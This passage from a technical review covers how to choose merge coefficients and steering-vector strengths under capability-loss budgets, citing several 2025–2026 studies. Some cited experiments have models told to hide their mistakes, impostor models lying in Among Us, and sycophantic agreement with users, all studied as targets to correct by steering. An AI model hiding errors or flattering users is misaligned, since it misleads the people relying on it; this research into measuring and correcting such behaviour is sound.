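LR-Merge helped most when there were many tasks or the starting merge was poor. It didn't improve AdaRank, which already adapts its merge to unlabeled images. With only two tasks, it gained just 0.05 points over RegMean, so merging two behavioral edits this way would probably gain little. Where the derivatives were taken again determined whether LR-Merge helped. On six tasks, it raised RegMean's accuracy from 87.5% to 90.6%, but with derivatives from the base model, accuracy fell to 83.7%.

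Matching the specialists' labels by ordinary gradient descent through the merged model worked as well as LR-Merge and took the same time, about 15 minutes. LR-Merge is much faster for solving the problem repeatedly, for instance with different subsets of the tasks. It solved twenty such problems in 17 minutes, while gradient descent run to convergence each time would take almost 20 hours.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. In a small test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model with five LoRAs, LR-Merge raised the share of correctly predicted next tokens from 57.1% to 57.8%. The forecast also ranked changes in loss fairly well when the model always saw the correct preceding tokens (a correlation of 0.77), but its correlation with the damage was only 0.02 when the model continued from its own text. Hidekel and Raviv therefore make no claim about generated text, where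 behavioral edits often do the most damage.

### How much capability to give up

All of these methods look for coefficients that make one model good at several tasks. Someone adding a behavioral edit also has to decide how much capability loss to accept in exchange for the behavior, and neither the weights nor the unlabeled examples contain that information.

Any automatic method that weighs one goal against another sets a limit on how much capability loss to accept, even if nobody chose that limit deliberately. Lee and colleagues tried Greedy Soup, which adds a specialist only if doing so lowers perplexity on 50 Wikipedia texts. It rejected both specialists and returned the base model. A method that accepts no loss will usually do this, because almost any edit makes ordinary predictions slightly worse.

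The search in *CABS+* has a less obvious limit on how much a merge can harm a task. It adds up the relative changes in the loss on each task, but multiplies every increase by 100. If a merge lowers the loss on one task by 20% and raises it on another by 1%, its total is −0.2 + 1 = 0.8, which is worse than no change. This penalty nearly rules out harming any task. However, the search measures changes relative to a merge in which every coefficient is 1, so it ignores any capability already lost in that merge.

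The quadratic approximation separates the two decisions clearly. Let a be the list of behavioral gains per unit of strength, and let λᵀQλ be the capability loss when the edits have strengths λ. The largest total gain for a loss of at most b comes from

λ = √(b / aᵀQ⁻¹a) · Q⁻¹a

The part Q⁻¹a sets the proportions between the edits, and the budget b affects only the overall scale. Suppose two edits each bring 10 points of gain per unit of strength and cost 2λ₁² + 8λ₂² points of capability:

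| Budget (points) | λ₁ | λ₂ | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 25 |

The ratio is 4 to 1 in both rows. No method could determine which row to choose, although a better one could estimate the ratio more accurately.

The simplest approach is to set a limit on capability loss, such as one point on written math problems, and then use the strongest edit that stays within it. The original task arithmetic experiments used a limit of this kind, a minimum accuracy on ImageNet. With several edits, one can choose their proportions by any of the methods above and then sweep a single multiplier for the whole merge, which takes far fewer tests than a full grid search.

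Checking that an edit stays within a small limit on capability loss takes a large test. If the edit changes 5% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the measured loss is about √(0.05/n) for n questions, so reducing it to half a percentage point takes 2,000 questions. The strongest edit that seems to stay within the limit is also likely to be one whose measured loss was too low by chance, so it should pass a second test on new questions before anyone relies on it.

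## Choosing the strength of a steering vector

One can also choose the strength of a steering vector by limiting capability loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding α*, the largest strength before the model's output clearly degenerates. They suggest then searching between 0 and α* for the strength that produces the most of the target behavior while keeping some measure of quality, such as cross-entropy, within a set limit.

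Their theory suggests that a degenerating model either gives a few tokens nearly all the probability or makes predictions that no longer depend on the prompt. Running the steered model once on a few unrelated prompts can reveal both signs, and it takes much less compute than a benchmark. If the output stays broken at every strength above α*, each check can halve the range that contains α*, so seven checks between 0 and 200 would locate it to within about 1.6.

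The numbers in this example are invented. Concept, relevance and fluency are average ratings from 0 to 2, and the loss is measured on a written math test.

| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Math loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.54 | 5 |
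| 8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.41 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 25 |
| 12 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 60 |

Suppose the model repeats itself only at a strength of 12, so α* is 10 on this grid. With a budget of 1 point, the best strength is 2, and the concept rating is 0.6. A budget of 5 points allows a strength of 6 and a rating of 1.3. Tripling the budget to 15 points allows a strength of 8, but the rating only rises to 1.5. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found that stronger effects generally bring larger side effects, so the choice of budget will usually matter this much.

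Even without the first step, any of these budgets would have ruled out a strength of 12. The first step is useful mainly when the quality test misses the damage, as MMLU did for the personas whose writing had become incoherent. It also avoids running a compute-heavy test at strengths that are clearly too high.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't give a value for either threshold and say the rule narrows the search without eliminating it. Degeneration can also be hard to recognize. Xenos and colleagues left punctuation concepts out of a study with human raters because text successfully steered toward punctuation looks broken.

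*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) set a budget by requiring an average coherence of at least 75. It tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, kept the combination with the highest trait score within that budget, and then tried strengths in steps of 0.1 around the winner. Each test used only five questions, so the differences between neighboring steps were probably mostly noise. The search also stopped as soon as any combination reached a trait score of 90 within the budget, which saves work but may miss a better combination.

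### The exchange rate inside a harmonic mean

Another approach is to combine several ratings into one score and choose the strength that maximizes it. *AxBench* (2025) uses the harmonic mean of concept (c), relevance to the instruction (r) and fluency (f), which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes out as

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

In the invented table, this score is highest at a strength of 6, where the model loses 5 points on math. The formula doesn't include math performance, so the score would still be highest at 6 if the loss there were 1 point or 20.

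The formula also determines how much fluency loss a gain in the concept rating can offset. For small changes, a gain of Δc offsets a fluency loss of (f/c)²Δc, where c is the concept rating and f is the fluency rating. If the concept rating is 1 and the fluency rating is 2, a concept gain of 0.01 offsets a fluency loss of 0.04. If the ratings are reversed, the same gain offsets a loss of only 0.0025, one-sixteenth as much. People can use the score without stating this trade-off or agreeing to it.

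*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) shows how much the criterion for choosing a strength matters. When the strength for each of ten concepts was chosen to maximize the concept rating, the average concept rating was 0.78. When it was chosen to maximize the harmonic mean of the concept, fluency and relevance ratings, the average harmonic mean was only 0.20. At strengths of 200 and above, fluency and relevance collapsed, so a stronger concept no longer raised the harmonic mean.

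Part of such a gap can come from the order of averaging. AxBench computes the harmonic mean separately for each answer, and a single zero rating makes that answer's score zero. For example, an answer rated 2, 2 and 0 and another rated 0, 2 and 2 both score zero, but their average ratings are 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

A single score makes methods easy to rank because it weighs behavioral change against capability loss the same way for every method. Someone who wants to use a steered model probably has a particular limit on capability loss in mind, and can set that limit directly as a budget.

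### Tuning on separate questions

The best of several noisy results looks better than it is. AxBench tries 14 strengths. If all 14 worked equally well and each average score had a standard error of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.17 too high on average. AxBench therefore chooses the strength on half of its instructions and reports the score on the other half. This removes the bias, but each half has only five instructions per concept, so the choice is still noisy.

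Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, split their data similarly, using half of 300 philosophy questions to choose the strengths and the other half to test them. They steered Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with whatever opinion the user states. For each vector they tried eight nonzero strengths, up to 5,000 in either direction for Gemma and up to 500 for Qwen. They set these ranges by hand after seeing at which strengths the models broke.

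They compared the vector with ten random vectors at each strength and chose the strength with the largest gap. They repeated this with five random seeds and kept the strength chosen most often. In Qwen, a vector built to reduce sycophancy lowered their main measure by 1.97, but random vectors at the same strength lowered it by 1.10 on average, so more than half of the apparent effect could have come from disturbing the model in any direction.

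Between 12% and 15% of the questions in each test also appeared in the tuning set for another seed, and Kelkar and colleagues haven't measured how much this overlap affected the results.

To test for broken output, the researchers showed the model every question twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time. A model that always picks the first answer therefore agrees with the user exactly half the time. They flagged a vector as degraded if the agreement rate was near 50% and the model's preference between the answers was close to what random vectors produced. The second condition is necessary because a vector for the role of "skeptic" successfully lowered Gemma's agreement rate from 59.7% to about 50%, and the first condition alone would have flagged that vector as degraded.

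However, they used the test only to flag results, not to choose strengths. For a "pacifist" vector in Qwen, the procedure selected a strength of 500, at which the model kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". Finding α* first would have ruled out that strength.

Kelkar and colleagues also didn't test general capabilities, so their method finds a strong effect without measuring how much it harms those capabilities. Qwen still answered correctly on all 16 factual claims when steered to be a skeptic or a judge. That is reassuring, but a model that got 15% of such claims wrong would still get all 16 right about 7% of the time.

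*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a first vector from 180 examples, chooses the strength on another 120, then rebuilds the vector from all 300 and tests it on new data. Rebuilding the vector makes fuller use of a small dataset. The final vector differs from the one used to choose the strength, but the difference should be small with this many examples.

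Even a clean data split can't show whether a strength suits a different use of the model. For example, the refusal vectors described earlier needed quite different strengths in chat and in agents that use tools.

### A different strength for each prompt

In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the text before it, so any single strength is a compromise between prompts. They leave a principled rule for adapting the strength to each prompt for future work.

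Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, measured how much the right strength varies. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language model labeled each answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. The success rate rose and then fell as strength increased. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the answers from under-steered to over-steered.

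They then trained a classifier to predict the label from up to the first six tokens of an answer by comparing the steered model's activations with the unsteered model's on the same text. It correctly labeled 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but mislabeled 20% to 37% of successful answers as under-steered, so it is better suited to finding α* than to finding the best strength below it.

The classifier still greatly reduces the computation needed for the search. For vectors made from a difference of averages, Fan and colleagues had 45 strengths to choose from. They tried the most promising ones first, up to 20 for each prompt, and stopped when the judge accepted an answer. This succeeded about 98% as often as trying all 45 and generated about 11% as many tokens. But it requires a judge for every prompt, and the judge checks answers only for the concept and coherence, so one with a factual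 error can pass.

### A different strength for each token

Changing the strength within an answer can limit the damage that builds up over many tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares several schedules. The simplest, prefix steering, applies the full strength at the first few positions and none afterward. Two others reduce the strength gradually:

linear decay: αₜ = α₀ · max(0, 1 − t/K)

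exponential decay: αₜ = α₀ · exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the token's position, α₀ is the starting strength, and K or τ sets how fast the strength declines. With α₀ = 8 and τ = 10, the strengths over a long answer add up to about 84, compared with 1,600 for a constant strength of 8 over 200 tokens. However, the steering effect may also fade as the strength declines, and there are two numbers to choose instead of one.

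Other methods set the strength from the activations. Dynamic Activation Composition, which *One Token Can Be Enough* also describes, steers weakly when steering would barely change the next-token probabilities. According to *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), MERA uses a classifier to separate desired from undesired activations and scales the steering strength by the distance to the classifier's boundary.

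*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether this kind of selectivity protects capabilities. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to hide their mistakes or to be cold toward people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

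They trained a classifier on 50 scenarios for each trait, with one good and one bad response to each. The classifier supplies a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m. An activation's position along the direction is ρ = h · v̂, and a position below m counts as misaligned. They compared three ways of using this:

- The fixed method is ordinary steering at every token. Its vector v points along v̂, and its length is the gap between the average good and bad positions.
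- The target method changes only tokens with ρ < m, and moves all of them to the position μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the good responses' positions.
- The mirror method also changes only tokens with ρ < m, but adds 2α(m − ρ)v̂. At α = 1 this reflects the activation across the boundary.

For honesty in Llama, they chose strengths of 4 for the fixed method, 36 for the target method and 4 for the mirror method. The next table shows what these strengths do to three tokens if m = 5, μ = 8, σ = 0.5 and the average bad position is 2. These positions are invented.

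| Token | Position | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dishonest | 1 | +24 | +25 | +32 |
| Neutral | 4.8 | +24 | +21.2 | +1.6 |
| Clearly honest | 7 | +24 | 0 | 0 |

The methods differ most on the neutral token. It lies just below the boundary, so the target method moves it almost as far as it moves a clearly dishonest one, while the mirror method barely moves it.

For Llama, an honest system prompt gave an honesty score of 93, and a compassionate one gave a compassion score of 81.

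| Method | Honesty | MMLU | Compassion | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Fixed | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by the 16 points mentioned earlier, even more than the fixed method did. This happened because ordinary text fell near or below Llama's honesty boundary. The mirror method lowered the score by only about 3 points. In Qwen, the target method preserved capabilities under honesty steering as well.

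The mirror method restored 38 points of honesty and the target method restored 53, so the comparison of their capability losses is uneven. A weaker setting of the target method would have lost less. The results for compassion are more convincing, because the mirror method had almost the same effect as the other two methods with hardly any loss.

The researchers set each strength to the value that produced the most of the trait while keeping at least 90% of the coherence of a model with a good system prompt. The target method met this threshold with a coherence of 87 out of 100, even though it had lost a fifth of its MMLU score, because coherence measures only whether the text is well written.

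The budget may not have limited the strength for honesty. Herbster and colleagues chose 36 for the target method and 4 for the mirror method in both Llama and Qwen, and these were the highest values they tried. A wider search might have found stronger settings that also stayed within the budget, presumably with a larger loss on MMLU.

They also chose the settings from the same results they report, so the trait scores are probably a little too high. MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, is a fairer check because they ran it without changing the settings. On MASK, Llama's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method, 77.1% with the fixed method and 75.5% with the mirror method.

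In Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty rather than worse play because, they say, these methods cause no measurable capability loss. But their MMLU results show a loss for the target method, so the mirror method's result is better evidence that honesty caused the increase.

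Selective steering also helped in long conversations. Under compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn with the fixed method, but stayed stable with the mirror method. Which tokens were steered mattered as much as the method. When the fixed method steered only the tokens Llama generated, not the prompt, honesty reached 38 instead of 75 at the same strength.

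Checking whether a prompt resembles the examples used to build the vector may reduce over-steering on neutral text. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses two factors to adjust the edit's strength. One weakens the edit if the activation already matches the desired behavior, and the other, a gate, weakens it if the prompt is unusual compared with a reference set. If the gate starts to close at the 90th percentile of unusualness, a prompt at the 95th gets half the strength, and a prompt more unusual than every reference example gets none. A model with an honesty vector could then answer an exam question with almost no steering. The cutoff is one more number to choose, and a strict one would also switch off steering for unfamiliar prompts that need it.

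### What can be predicted before steering

Some vectors are unreliable at any strength, and the examples used to build them can give a warning. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun studied 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, using questions with two possible answers. Each pair of examples gives an activation difference dᵢ, and the steering vector v is their average. Their agreement is

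agreement = (1/n) · Σ cos(dᵢ, v)

Suppose one vector comes from the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another from (1, 2) and (1, −2). Both pairs average to (1, 0), but the agreement is 0.995 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. Braun found that steering was more reliable for behaviors with higher agreement, and for those where the vector's direction clearly separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

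*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun et al., 2025) reports that steering moved 29% to 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. If a vector moves 60% of questions by 3 points per unit of strength and the other 40% by −2 points, the average effect is 1 point per unit. Doubling the strength would double that average, but it would also double the harm to the 40%. Low agreement is therefore a reason to build a better vector rather than increase the strength. Even high agreement doesn't determine which strength to use.

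Side effects on other behaviors are also partly predictable. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues measured how steering each behavior changed all 67 behaviors in their study, in three models. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths that didn't produce degenerate text, much like the first step of the two-step rule, and then tested five strengths within it. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviors they tested showed a side effect.

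Most side effects grew nearly in proportion to strength within that range, so halving the strength should roughly halve them. This fits the earlier reasoning about small edits.

The similarity between two steering vectors, a common shortcut for predicting their effects, explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity is the same whichever vector is applied, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each vector affected the other's behavior, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Low similarity to the model's refusal direction was also no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

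Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the vector through the model. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learn a matrix W that predicts how a change at the steered layer appears a few layers later, and a direction r that indicates each behavior there. The forecast for the effect of vector vᵢ on behavior j is

forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

For the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

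The forecast can help someone decide which behaviors to test before relying on a vector, but it doesn't predict how large a side effect will be at a given strength. A behavior's average response to other vectors predicted which side effects would be largest better than the forecast did, but finding that average requires steering the model many times. The forecasts also cover behaviors rated by a language model, not accuracy on math or knowledge tests, so keeping capability loss within a limit still requires testing capabilities separately.
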